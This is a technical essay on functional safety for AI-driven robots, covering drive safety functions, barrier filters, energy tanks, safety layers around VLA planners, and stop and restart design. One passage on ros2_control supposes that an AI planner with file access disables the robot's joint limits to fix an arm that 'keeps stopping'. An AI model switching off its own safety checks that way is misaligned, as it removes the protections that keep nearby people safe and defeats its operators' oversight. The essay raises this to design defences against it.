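Some new safety systems let AI perception loosen a limit. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* describes a driverless forklift that loads a trailer under fixed cameras. The software sends a command to mute the forklift's safety function when the forklift is inside the trailer and no people are detected there or in a restricted area. It restores the function when a person appears or the forklift leaves. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* says the benefit is that robots can work at full speed while nobody is nearby.

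An ordinary safety scanner also seems to break the rule, because it lets the example arm move faster when the person is farther away. Engineers accept this because the scanner's rate of dangerous failure has a known upper bound and the scanner works independently of the planner. The rule should therefore be that a component may raise a limit only if there is evidence that its rate of dangerous failure is bounded. A planner has no such bound, so it may only lower limits.

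NVIDIA's *Getting Started* describes a monitor that compares every camera frame with normal images and reports a blocked, fogged or corrupted view. If messages stop, arrive out of order or become too old, NVIDIA's system restores the safety function and keeps it active until someone requests a release and the faults have cleared.

These safeguards cannot detect when the AI misses a person in a clear image. The example program counts people as they cross a virtual line at the trailer's entrance. If the cameras miss someone entering, the count stays at zero and the program may mute the safety function with that person inside. If they miss someone leaving, the function only stays active longer than necessary.

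Placing the cameras and the decision program outside the forklift also adds an unprotected interval. One of the connection checks sends a message only every 2 s, and a person can walk 3.2 m in that time. If each mute command expired quickly, the forklift could restore its own protection after losing the connection. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* says the program supports only one forklift in the area, because with several it might send a command to the wrong one.

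TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, has inspected the concept, but a concept inspection does not show how often a particular detector misses people in a particular warehouse.

A safety computer on the robot does not need a link to the building's cameras. In June 2026 NVIDIA introduced such a system, based on the IGX Thor computer. One part of the chip, the safety island, has its own power, clock and connections, so it can keep running if the main processor crashes. NVIDIA rates the island as suitable for safety functions at SIL 3, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours of operation, on average. Agility is building the computer into the system that detects people around its humanoid robot, Digit.

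The rating applies to the hardware and puts no bound on how often a neural network on the same computer overlooks a person. Before a learned detector could raise a speed limit, it would need separate evidence that it reliably detects people, including those who are poorly lit, unusually dressed or partly hidden.

One error can mislead both the planner and the safety computer if they use the same camera and the same object labels. But sharing some information could prevent unnecessary stops, for example by telling the safety computer what the robot is carrying. Amit Goel of NVIDIA told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and share more context.

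*Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) warns that shared failures can defeat several safeguards at once, and recommends testing the safeguards together as well as separately. In its example, a robot carrying a mug may have to abandon its motion and put the mug down, which requires finding a suitable surface. A camera fault could therefore affect the original command, the decision to refuse it and the fallback.

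## How controllers and motor drives enforce the limits

A drive carries out each command by supplying current to a motor, so it is the last place where a limit can take effect. It can measure its motor's speed, position and torque, but not where the tool is or how close a person is standing. Limits on the tool therefore depend on the controller and the robot's safety system, which combine readings from all the joints.

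### Safety functions in the drive

IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), better known as IEC 61800-5-2, sets out the safety functions that manufacturers can build into a drive. DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, explains that they serve situations in which a machine has to run with its protective equipment disabled. Five of them matter most for robots:

| Function | What the drive does |
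|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Cuts the power that lets the motor produce torque |
| Safe stop 1 | Brakes the motor, then applies safe torque off |
| Safe stop 2 | Brakes the motor, then holds it still under power |
| Safely limited speed | Stops the motor if it exceeds a set speed |
| Safely limited torque | Keeps the motor from exceeding a set torque |

Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, notes that the three stops match stop categories 0, 1 and 2 in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

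Schneider Electric warns that safe torque off lets the motor coast to a standstill rather than braking it, and that a hanging load needs an external brake if holding it up is a safety requirement.

Safe stop 1 comes in several variants. In the one Schneider Electric labels SS1-d, the drive keeps the deceleration within set limits. In another, the drive starts braking, then cuts the torque when a timer runs out. If the example arm's braking failed at full speed, a 0.4 s timer would let the tool travel 40 cm before the drive cut the torque.

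After a safe stop 2, the motor keeps its full torque available. Nidec's *Drives and machine safety* (2018) recommends this for parts that would otherwise fall out of position.

With safely limited speed, as ABB describes it, the drive monitors the motor's speed and triggers a stop if the motor goes too fast. It usually doesn't slow the motor down to the limit. If the limit corresponds to 0.50 m/s at the tool and the planner commands 0.60 m/s, the example arm stops. Engineers therefore add an ordinary speed limiter in the controller, set somewhat lower, so that the arm keeps working and the drive stops it only when the controller fails.

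The drive also takes time to react. If the example arm can accelerate as hard as it brakes, at 3.3 m/s², it can gain 0.03 m/s for every 10 ms of delay. With a 10 ms delay, the drive's limit has to be 0.47 m/s or lower to keep the tool below 0.50 m/s.

The tool speed and force that a joint limit allows depend on the tool's distance from the joint. A joint turning at one radian per second moves a tool at 0.3 m/s if it is 0.3 m away and at 0.8 m/s if it is 0.8 m away. Force decreases with distance, so a torque of 40 newton metres gives 133 N at 0.3 m but 50 N at 0.8 m. An engineer who relies on the drives alone has to set the speed limit for the longest reach and the torque limit for the shortest, which makes the arm slow and weak in most poses.

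IEC 61800-5-2 explicitly excludes cybersecurity and the validity of commands sent to the drive, so the controller still has to check a command's age.

### Two channels and Performance Level d

Performance Level d in ISO 13849-1 covers an average of one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million. A robot running day and night would average at least 114 years between such failures, and a thousand robots would have about one to nine a year. Most would injure nobody, because a failed speed limit can hurt someone only if the arm also goes too fast before someone finds the fault.

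The dangerous failure rate covers the whole chain from sensor to motor, so it is the sum of the parts' rates. Suppose six joint drives each fail dangerously 0.1 times per million hours, the scanner 0.2 times and the safety computer 0.1 times. The total is 0.9 per million hours, just within the level.

In the two-channel designs that commonly meet this level, each channel has its own processor and, ideally, its own position sensor, and either can stop the robot. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ and a check finds the fault within a time T, both fail together at a rate of roughly

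λ² × T

If each channel fails once per 100,000 hours and is checked every eight hours, separate faults will disable both channels less than once in a billion hours. But some faults, such as a power surge or a mistake in software that both channels run, disable both at once. If these make up only 2 per cent of failures, they will occur twice in ten million hours, about 250 times as often as separate faults disable both channels. The total still meets level d, but making the channels more independent would reduce it far more than checking them more often.

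The stopping time an engineer may rely on can depend on which faults the rating covers. Universal Robots (2018) gives two emergency stopping times for its older UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms. A normal stop takes up to about 300 ms on the UR3 and 400 ms on the others. If all joint monitoring failed at once, the robot would keep moving at top speed until the power went off after 524 ms, and could take 1,250 ms to stop. A person walks 0.64 m in 400 ms and 2.0 m in 1,250 ms. Both stop functions meet level d, but only the slower one has the two-channel structure in which no single fault disables the stop.

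### How one setting changes another

A robot's safety system combines the joint readings, so an engineer can set limits for the tool itself. The manual for the UR15, a current arm from Universal Robots, lists limits on the speed and force of the tool and elbow, and on the robot's mechanical power, momentum, stopping time and stopping distance. A second set of limits applies in a reduced mode, which starts when the tool crosses a chosen plane or when an external device, such as a scanner, sends a signal.

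Several of these settings restrict speed indirectly. The manual gives the example of a stopping time of 300 ms, which makes the robot limit its speed so that it can always stop within that time. For the example arm, counting its reaction time of 0.1 s as part of the stop, an illustrative set of limits works out as follows:

| Setting | Chosen limit | Highest speed it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | 0.80 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
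| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.67 m/s |
| Momentum, with an effective mass of 15 kg | 9 kg·m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| Stopping distance | 0.10 m | 0.55 m/s |
| Power, while pushing with 100 N | 50 W | 0.50 m/s |

The lowest speed limit applies, so the arm never moves faster than 0.55 m/s, even if the tool speed setting is raised above its current 0.80 m/s.

A shorter stop lets the arm work closer to people. If the stopping time is 0.3 s and no stricter limit applies, the arm needs 0.92 m of separation at its new top speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.20 m at 1.0 m/s.

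According to DGUV, force or torque monitoring normally also needs safe speed monitoring, because the robot keeps pressing during its reaction time. DGUV also advises safe position monitoring where the arm must not reach the neck or head.

When the robot exceeds one of these limits, it makes a category 0 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*. The settings are therefore a last resort, and a higher level of the control system has to keep ordinary commands within the limits.

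### Clipping and projection

The simplest limiting software clips the command by replacing any value above the limit with the limit. In ros2_control, the part of ROS that runs controllers, the *JointSaturationLimiter* does this for joint position, velocity and acceleration.

Clipping each joint's speed separately can move the tool off its path. Suppose one joint moves the tool forward at 0.8 m/s while another moves it sideways at 0.2 m/s, and each has a limit of 0.4 m/s. Clipping halves the forward speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. By the time the tool has gone 0.4 m forward, it is 10 cm to the side of the planned path, where there may be a cup or a hand. Multiplying both speeds by 0.5 would have slowed the tool but kept it on the path.

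Scaling cannot help when the planned path itself leads somewhere forbidden. Software can then project the command onto the permitted set, which means choosing the permitted command closest to the one requested:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all permitted u

The planner issues the command u₀, and the robot executes u. If u₀ leads diagonally into a wall, projection removes the part that points at the wall and keeps the part that runs along it, so the robot follows a path that the planner did not choose.

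### Control barrier functions

The filter that Brunke and colleagues used to keep a cup of water away from books relies on a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the robot may approach a forbidden region. In its simplest form, every command must satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where h is the distance to the region and α is a positive constant.

In one dimension, let h be the distance from the example arm's tool to a fixed boundary. If the tool approaches at speed v, then dh/dt is −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α at 2 per second, the limits are:

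| Distance to the boundary | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s |
| 0 | 0 |

If the tool is 0.25 m from the boundary and the planner commands 0.9 m/s towards it and 0.3 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the boundary to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

A larger α lets the arm work faster near the boundary but requires harder braking. An arm that follows the limit exactly decelerates at αv. For α = 2, this is 2 m/s² at full speed, well below the example arm's maximum of 3.3 m/s². With α = 10, the arm would need 10 m/s², three times that maximum, so it would cross the boundary. With a delay of 0.1 s in the distances the filter uses, the arm in this simple model also crosses the boundary for any α above about 3.7.

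The condition also has to include the hazard's movement. If a person is 0.5 m away and walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, a filter that treats the person as stationary lets the arm approach at up to 1.0 m/s. With the person's speed included, the condition becomes v + 1.6 ≤ 2 × 0.5, so the arm would have to back away at 0.6 m/s or faster. Stopping is not enough, and if something blocks the arm's retreat, no command satisfies the condition.

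### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a number in software that limits how much energy a controller may put into the robot's motion. Each time the controller accelerates the arm, the software subtracts the energy supplied. When the tank reaches its minimum level, the software blocks any force that would add more energy.

In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, the robot's kinetic energy and the energy in the tank add up to a constant as long as nothing touches the robot. The kinetic energy can therefore never exceed

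starting kinetic energy + starting tank energy − minimum tank level

For a hand clamped under the example arm, the contact limit of 140 N corresponds to 0.13 J. A tank with that much usable energy lets the arm accelerate from rest to 0.13 m/s, the same limit as before. The software enforces this limit by multiplying force by speed, so it doesn't need the arm's effective mass, which engineers often estimate badly.

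A person who pushes the arm adds energy from outside the tank. The framework counts that energy too, and adds damping if it would break the limit. It can also change the limit when a different part of the person's body becomes the closest. When the tank runs low, the software can either project the force onto the permitted set, which may change its direction, or scale the force down, which keeps its direction. All the tests were in simulation.

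Zanella and colleagues argue that an energy tank does not make a robot safe by itself, contrary to a common belief. A tank of any finite size guarantees that the controller is "passive", meaning that it cannot generate unlimited energy, and this keeps the robot stable in contact with many kinds of surroundings. But the tank has no effect until it is empty, so a tank with 7.5 J lets the example arm reach full speed, with 57 times the energy allowed for a clamped hand.

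Even a small tank can release its energy too suddenly, so Zanella and colleagues recommend limiting power as well. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) does both around a learned policy by multiplying each force command by

γ = min(1, P/p, E/(p·Δt))

P is the permitted power, p is the power the command would use, E is the energy left in the tank and Δt is the length of a step. Suppose the example arm has 0.13 J in its tank and a power limit of 5 W, and a command would use 20 W for 20 ms. The software scales the command to a quarter, which uses 0.10 J. If the next command would also use 20 W for 20 ms, the software scales it to 7.5 per cent, which uses the remaining 0.03 J and empties the tank.

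Power is positive in the formula whether the force speeds the arm up or slows it down, so braking also drains the tank. An empty tank scales a braking force to zero, and another part of the system would then have to stop the arm.

### Tests around learned planners

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, put a safety layer called ATACOM behind π0, a VLA trained on data from many robots. When a command would cross the edge of the permitted region, ATACOM converts it into a motion along that edge. π0 ran 15 times a second and ATACOM 60 times, so ATACOM could correct a command as the arm moved.

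A real Franka arm picked up fruit, balls and other objects and put them in a box. Without the layer, it often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, every run stayed within the limits and the average success rate was about the same, though successful runs took 25 s instead of 23 s. The layer helped in the easiest task, because an arm grasps more accurately when it doesn't bump into the table.

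The robot's task was easier than it would have been outside the laboratory because the team drew the boxes around obstacles by hand and used several depth cameras. The method needs the robot's state and a formula for every limit, so it cannot avoid an object that nobody has described.

Later tests used automatic detection, and their results were less consistent. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, built a barrier filter around π0.5. A vision-language model identifies the object to avoid, a detector locates it, and the filter encloses it in an ellipsoid that follows it through the camera images. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm.

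Across six simulated conditions, most with a moving object, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent. A collision was defined as any disturbance of more than 1 mm. The share of runs with recorded contact fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent. Task success barely changed, at 62.9 per cent without the filter and 61.4 per cent with it. In tests on a real robot, a small arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

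Better perception would remove only part of the remaining collisions. In one condition, the collision rate was 22.4 per cent with the full system and still 18.4 per cent when the filter received the object's exact shape and motion. The elbow and upper arm had no ellipsoids, the filter ignored the object's speed between updates, and when it found no permitted command it executed the planner's original one. That fallback is wrong for a robot near people, because it removes the filter's protection exactly when every option looks dangerous.

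Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, report real-arm tests from November 2026 in which a similar filter prevented every collision but often left the robot unable to finish. An obstacle always blocked the direct path, and the arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. The team tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, another VLA, with 20 runs per combination. The table shows how often the robot completed the task without a collision:

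| Filter and training | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, ordinary demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter, ordinary demonstrations | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, demonstrations along varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, demonstrations of ways round obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the arm completed 30 to 70 per cent of the tasks but hit the obstacle every time. With the filter and ordinary training, the detour took the arm to positions that were missing from the model's training data, and the model couldn't continue the task from there. Training on demonstrations along varied paths fixed much of this, with no need to stage collisions. All the models received the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from the variety of paths.

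Training π0.5 on varied paths did not make the filter unnecessary. With the filter off, the model avoided the obstacle in 80 per cent of sponge runs, but in only 50 per cent when the obstacle differed from those in training.

A filter can also keep the arm out of unfamiliar positions by slowing it along its planned path. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) extend SARA shield's verified-stop method to whole action chunks and run the check 1,000 times a second. Their planner receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the robot does not make the planner's inputs unusual.

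In three simulated tasks with an object moving across the table, the unprotected robot succeeded in 91 per cent of runs on average. With path-following stops, it succeeded in 69 per cent when no contact was allowed and 72 per cent when gentle contact was allowed. It succeeded in 4 per cent with a barrier filter that pushed the arm aside, and in 41 to 44 per cent when each step in a chunk was treated as a separate motion.

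The 4 per cent is hard to reconcile with Agarwal's filter, which barely reduced task success. The planners, tasks and filters all differed, so neither figure is a general property of barrier functions. The best response also depends on the obstacle. Stopping on the path works if a hand or a cart soon moves away, but an arm that waits for the obstacle on Huang and colleagues' table would wait forever. For the example arm, stopping is better when a person is in the way, and a detour is better for a crate left on the bench, provided the planner has been trained to make them.

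The learned filters in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* do not need written formulas for the limits, but the ones that used camera images let the robot collide in 46 to 72 per cent of simulated scenes in the grabbing and wiping tasks.

### Why most of these filters are not safety-rated

The proofs behind barrier functions and energy tanks are sound, but they rely on assumptions that ordinary hardware does not guarantee. For a barrier function, the proof assumes that the filter receives the true distance to the hazard and that the robot does what the filter commands. Agarwal states that the formal guarantee covers a fixed hazard with exact measurements, and treats the reduction in collisions on the deployed system as an experimental result. Römer and colleagues allow for errors up to a known size in measuring people and objects, but this does not cover a person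 the detector misses.

Most filters also run on general-purpose computers without a second channel. A memory fault or a slow solver can produce a wrong command, and the filter may not detect it. Designers could build safety-rated versions of the simpler filters. The one-dimensional barrier above needs only one multiplication and one comparison, which two processors can easily check against each other. A filter that uses a camera, a detector and an optimisation over five ellipsoids is much harder to rate.

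Test results alone cannot establish that a filter is safe, and the same is true of a planner. All 240 filtered runs in Huang and colleagues' main experiment were free of collisions, but that shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the collision rate is below about 1.2 per cent per run.

A filter of this kind can still run in a layer above the rated limits and make them trip less often. If the filter fails and commands 1.5 m/s, the example arm's rated speed limit stops the arm.

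### Faults in the limits themselves

A performance level describes how often the equipment fails. It does not count cases in which the equipment works perfectly with the wrong settings.

An incorrect payload setting is a common error. Many arms estimate contact force from motor torque after subtracting the weight they are set to carry. If the example arm carries 2 kg but its payload is set to zero, the controller treats the 20 N of weight as an outside force pulling the tool down. When the arm presses down on a hand with 140 N, the controller registers only 120 N. A force limit of 120 N, chosen to stay below the 140 N threshold, then leaves no margin. The error also affects an energy tank, which relies on the controller to cancel gravity. Lowering an unrecorded 2 kg load by 10 cm releases 2 J, about 15 times the energy allowed for a clamped hand.

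Universal Robots' speed limits apply at the flange where the tool attaches and at two tool positions that the user defines, so they may not cover the tip of a longer object. If the gripper picks up a 0.3 m rod and the wrist turns it at two radians per second, the tip moves at 0.6 m/s while the flange hardly moves. This is more likely to happen when an AI planner chooses its own tools, because nobody enters the new length. Engineers can define a tool position at the tip of the longest object within reach, but this also slows the arm when it holds something shorter.

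Universal Robots' safety system neither protects nor monitors the gripper or anything else the user attaches. A 120 N force limit on the arm does not stop a gripper from closing on a finger with more force, so the gripper needs its own limit. The arm also limits wrist clamping torque by default. If someone disables that limit, the three wrist joints may exceed the force limits for the tool and elbow.

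Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* lists a monitoring version of each motion function, marked with an M. Safely limited speed (SLS) stops a motor that exceeds the limit, but SLS-M only reports the excess. If nothing is connected to act on that report, the arm keeps moving above the limit.

Limits in ordinary software are easy to switch off. In ros2_control, one parameter turns off joint limits for the whole robot, and one line in the robot's description file turns them off for a single joint. These settings are convenient during development, but a planner that can write files or run programs on the same computer could change either one, perhaps while trying to fix an arm that "keeps stopping". Engineers should keep the limits where the planner's account cannot write, and have the controller compare them with an approved copy at every start. The ros2_control start-up message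 helps because it lists which limits are active for each joint. In the documentation's example, position, velocity and effort limits are on, while acceleration and jerk limits are off.

Like any check in the controller, a filter works only on commands that pass through it, so the drives should accept commands from only one program.

The order of the checks also matters. Suppose a barrier filter has turned the tool so that it moves parallel to a wall, at 0.8 m/s forward and 0.2 m/s sideways. If a joint limiter after the filter then cuts the forward speed to 0.4 m/s, the tool slows down but also changes direction, and it approaches the wall at almost 0.1 m/s. Including the joint limits in the filter's calculation avoids this, as long as the filter still checks the final command sent to the drives.

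## What the robot does when a command is refused or expires

Standing still is not always the safest thing for a robot to do after the controller refuses a command, so engineers have to choose a safe state in advance for each robot and task. The safe state is the condition the robot should end up in after a refusal.

A robot can sometimes keep moving after a command is refused. If the example arm's controller rejects a new chunk because its steps are too far apart, the arm can continue with the old chunk until that chunk's steps expire. It then has no valid steps left and must stop. The hazard-based freshness window already allows for the stop, so braking can begin at expiry.

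Stopping partway through a task can create a new hazard. An arm that freezes while pouring hot water keeps pouring. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, therefore recommends that engineers approve beforehand how the robot will exit each action. For the pouring arm, that could mean tilting the jug upright before stopping.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* and Universal Robots' *Glossary* describe how they work on a robot arm:

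| Category | How the arm stops | Motor power | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and each joint brakes as fast as it can | Off immediately | The arm may leave its path |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm | Off once the arm is still | The arm stays on its path |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm and hold it still | Stays on | The arm stays on its path |

Category 0 suits a fault in the control system, because it does not rely on that system to brake. Categories 1 and 2 keep the arm on a path the controller has already checked, but they need working motors and software.

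A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. A device such as a light curtain or scanner usually triggers a protective stop, which Universal Robots calls a safeguard stop. On the company's arms, the emergency stop is category 1 and the safeguard stop is category 2. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* tells users to treat the emergency stop as an additional measure, not a safeguard. An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

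### Choosing a safe state

When commands run out, a robot can hold its position, slow down, finish the path it has already checked, retreat, release its force or cut its power. The best choice depends on what keeps the robot and its load in place:

| Robot | Suitable response | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Arm near a person | Brake along the checked path, then hold position | Holding position while pressing on someone |
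| Wheeled robot indoors | Slow down and stop on the checked path, clear of doors if possible | Blocking an exit or a walkway |
| Drone | Hover, then land | Cutting power in the air |
| Gripper holding a load | Keep the present grip | Dropping the load |
| Robot pressing on a person | Release the force, then back away slightly | Holding position or locking the brakes |

A drone that loses power 10 m up hits the ground at about 14 m/s. Hovering avoids this but drains the battery, so the drone needs a time limit after which it lands.

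If the example arm's gripper opens 1 m above the floor, its 2 kg load lands with about 20 J of energy, roughly 150 times what is allowed for a clamped hand. A gripper should therefore stay closed without power, for example with a spring, unless it has closed on someone's finger, in which case it has to open.

Retreating is riskier than it looks, because the arm moves again after something has gone wrong. Retracing its path at low speed is usually safest, as long as the arm's sensors show the path is still clear.

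### A clamped hand and a car in traffic

Suppose the example arm has pinned a hand against the bench with 280 N, the limit for brief contact. It must bring the force below 140 N, the limit for sustained contact, within half a second. A category 2 stop can make the arm hold its position and keep pressing. A category 0 stop may not free the hand either, because the brakes lock the joints in place.

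The arm has to move to release the hand, but not far. At the stiffness used for the contact limits, backing away by 1.9 mm halves the force, and backing away by 3.7 mm removes it. The controller should also check the rest of the arm, since backing the tool away could close a gap at the elbow.

Alternatively, the motors can apply just enough force to support the weight of the arm and its load, so that the person can push the arm away. If the payload setting is wrong, the arm may sink onto the person's hand.

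People nearby also need to know how to free someone from a robot. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. He climbed over a safety fence and accidentally started a robot arm, which crushed him. Opening the fence would have cut the power, but his colleagues did not know this and could not help until someone switched the robot off.

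A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. Automotive engineers therefore aim for a "minimum risk condition", such as being stopped at the roadside. The car needs steering, working sensors and time to get there. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that highly automated vehicles have to perform fallback actions that human operators used to perform.

Indoor robots have a milder version of the problem, like the stopped robot that pedestrians walked into in Iqbal's simulations.

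### Humanoids that fall

A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. A 90 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor can release almost 800 J if it falls, about a hundred times the energy of the example arm at full speed.

Braking too hard can also knock a humanoid robot over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that a robot with one foot in the air generally cannot freeze and has to finish its step first. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the stop command arrives, and the separation distance has to allow for the longest stopping time. The balancing software also has to keep working after the stop, and nobody has established how often it fails dangerously.

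Agility Robotics has changed how its humanoid, Digit, stops. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version had an external safety controller and would fall if communication failed. The company then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the joints powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over. Agility still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

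In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. According to *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, an independent safety controller can make the robot avoid people, stop or sit down. A seated robot has less far to fall, but sitting down takes longer than stopping, so the robot has to detect the person earlier.

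Customers have not yet tested this in daily work, since early access is due in the first half of 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as still riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, train a neural network to estimate the chance that a humanoid can stop upright from its current state. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops while it still can. A higher threshold is more cautious but interrupts the robot's work more often.

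*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) also covers what to do when it is too late for the robot to stop upright. The system estimates the robot's chance of stopping and how close it is to falling 50 times a second. It attempts an upright stop only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings. Otherwise the joints only resist motion, which damps the robot's fall.

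The stopping software succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated stops that started from human movements not in its training data. The success rate stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 m/s and fell at speeds between 2 and 3 m/s.

A separate simulation of 16,161 stops shows what the choice between stopping and falling costs:

| | Upright stop would succeed | Upright stop would fail |
|---|---|---|
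| System attempts the stop | 13,873 | 31 |
| System chooses the damped fall | 1,491 | 766 |

Always attempting the stop would have caused 797 uncontrolled falls. The rule prevents 766 of them but causes 2,257 damped falls, 1,491 of them unnecessary. It therefore reduces total harm only if an uncontrolled fall is at least about three times as harmful as a damped one. Long and colleagues did not measure this ratio, and it probably depends on whether anyone is standing next to the robot. The system also makes more mistakes in unfamiliar situations. On the unseen human movements, it still approved 18.5 per cent of the stops that failed, even when both estimates had to agree.

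On a real Unitree G1, a small humanoid, the stop failed in 6 of 120 trials with four easier movements and in 28 of 30 with the hardest. The team did not record the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the estimates themselves, so these trials are a weak test of the estimates.

Methods that reduce damage to a falling robot may not protect bystanders. *SafeFall* (2025) detects an unavoidable fall and moves the robot to limit damage to its own hardware. A posture that protects the robot's head and hands could still bring its full weight down on a person.

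### Why a stop command never expires

Stop commands should have no expiry time, because acting on an old one usually only delays work, whereas an old motion command can send an arm into someone. The controller should also not wait for a planner, a database or a second model to approve a stop. If a supervisor takes one second to approve it, the example arm travels another metre at full speed.

A stop also has to cancel motion commands that are still on their way. Suppose the example arm is moving at quarter speed and someone stops it just after it has sent an image to the server. The arm comes to rest within 0.2 s, including its full reaction time. The new chunk arrives 273 ms after the image was sent, and its first step would take effect at an age of 339 ms. This is within the 0.48 s window, so the chunk passes the age check and the arm starts moving again.

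A stop flag and a version number, as in *NavGPT-3*, would block the chunk whenever it arrived. Emptying the robot's queue would not be enough, because the chunk was still on the server or in the network when the stop came.

A delayed copy of a stop command may arrive after someone has restarted the robot. The robot should stop again, because it cannot distinguish a delayed copy from a new stop command. Commands to resume, open the gripper or back away cause motion, so they need expiry times and checks like any other motion command.

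The robot's own controller, rather than the stop command, should determine how the robot stops. A humanoid in mid-stride and an arm on a bench need different manoeuvres, and only the controller has current readings of the robot's balance and load.

### Wired buttons and tablets

Standard Bots' *Safety* gives worst-case response times for the company's RO1 arm:

| Source of the stop | Time to detect it | Total response time |
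|---|---|---|
| Wired emergency stop | 50 ms | 600 ms |
| Stop on a tablet or in a browser | 1,000 ms | 1,600 ms |

With these detection times, the example arm at full speed would travel 5 cm before it detected the wired stop and 1 m before it detected the tablet stop. A poor network connection could make the tablet figures worse.

Standard Bots connects each safety device with a pair of wires and treats a loss of voltage on either wire as a stop signal, so a cut cable stops the robot. If a tablet loses its connection, a stop command sent from its screen never arrives. An on-screen button is useful for ending a program that is going wrong, but people near the robot need a wired button within reach.

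A wireless stop can work more like a wired one if the robot has a watchdog, which stops the robot when safety messages don't arrive in time. In the humanoid cell that Siemens researchers built for *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a safety message normally took 30 to 39 ms, and the watchdog's time limit was at most 192 ms. The researchers broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 s. A person can walk 2.1 m in 1.3 s, so the robot still needs plenty of space around it.

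### Restarting after a stop

Anyone should be able to stop a robot, but permission to restart it should be limited to a few and should exclude the planner, whose command may have caused the stop. In the Siemens cell, the robot restarts only after an operator clears the area or releases the emergency button, and then confirms the restart on a control panel.

Universal Robots allows either an automatic or a manual restart after a safeguard stop. The right choice depends on the sensor. A scanner that covers the whole area can show that a person has left. A light curtain detects someone only while they cross it, so its beams are clear again even if the person is standing next to the robot. After a light curtain triggers a stop, someone who can see the entire area should confirm that it is empty before the robot restarts.

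Convenient restarts can be too easy to trigger. Doosan lets a user resume work after a protective stop by pushing the arm, if this function is on and the tool is inside a zone set up for collaboration. Someone who bumps into the arm could therefore restart it by accident. On the RO1, a user presses "Play" to restart the routine after a collision, and can do so without finding out what the arm hit.

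Several people or programs may try to restart the same robot. According to Universal Robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires a safety-rated restart interlock and allows only one source to command the robot at a time. While a technician is controlling the robot directly from the handheld panel, other programs cannot start a motion.

The planner has to observe the scene again before the robot moves, because people often remove a part, free a hand or push the arm aside during a stop. If someone has moved the arm, the next step of a saved chunk may be so far away that the speed limit stops the arm again at once.

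The controller should therefore delete the old chunk and request one based on a new image, which adds only a fraction of a second to the stop. Any language model above the VLA also needs to check its record of the task, because the cup it last recorded as being in the gripper may now be on the bench.

Getting up after a fall is also a restart. Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robot Gets Back Up After Falling* shows the robot Digit standing up by itself in a laboratory. In a workplace, someone may be kneeling beside it to inspect it, so the robot should stay down until a person has cleared the area.

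### The cost of false stops

Even a very accurate monitor can stop a robot often if it runs many times a second. At 50 checks a second, it makes 180,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the robot stops unnecessarily about 14 times in an eight-hour shift. If each manual restart takes two minutes, the robot is stopped for almost half an hour of that shift.

Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 stops can shorten the life of the joint brakes and advises using them only when unavoidable.

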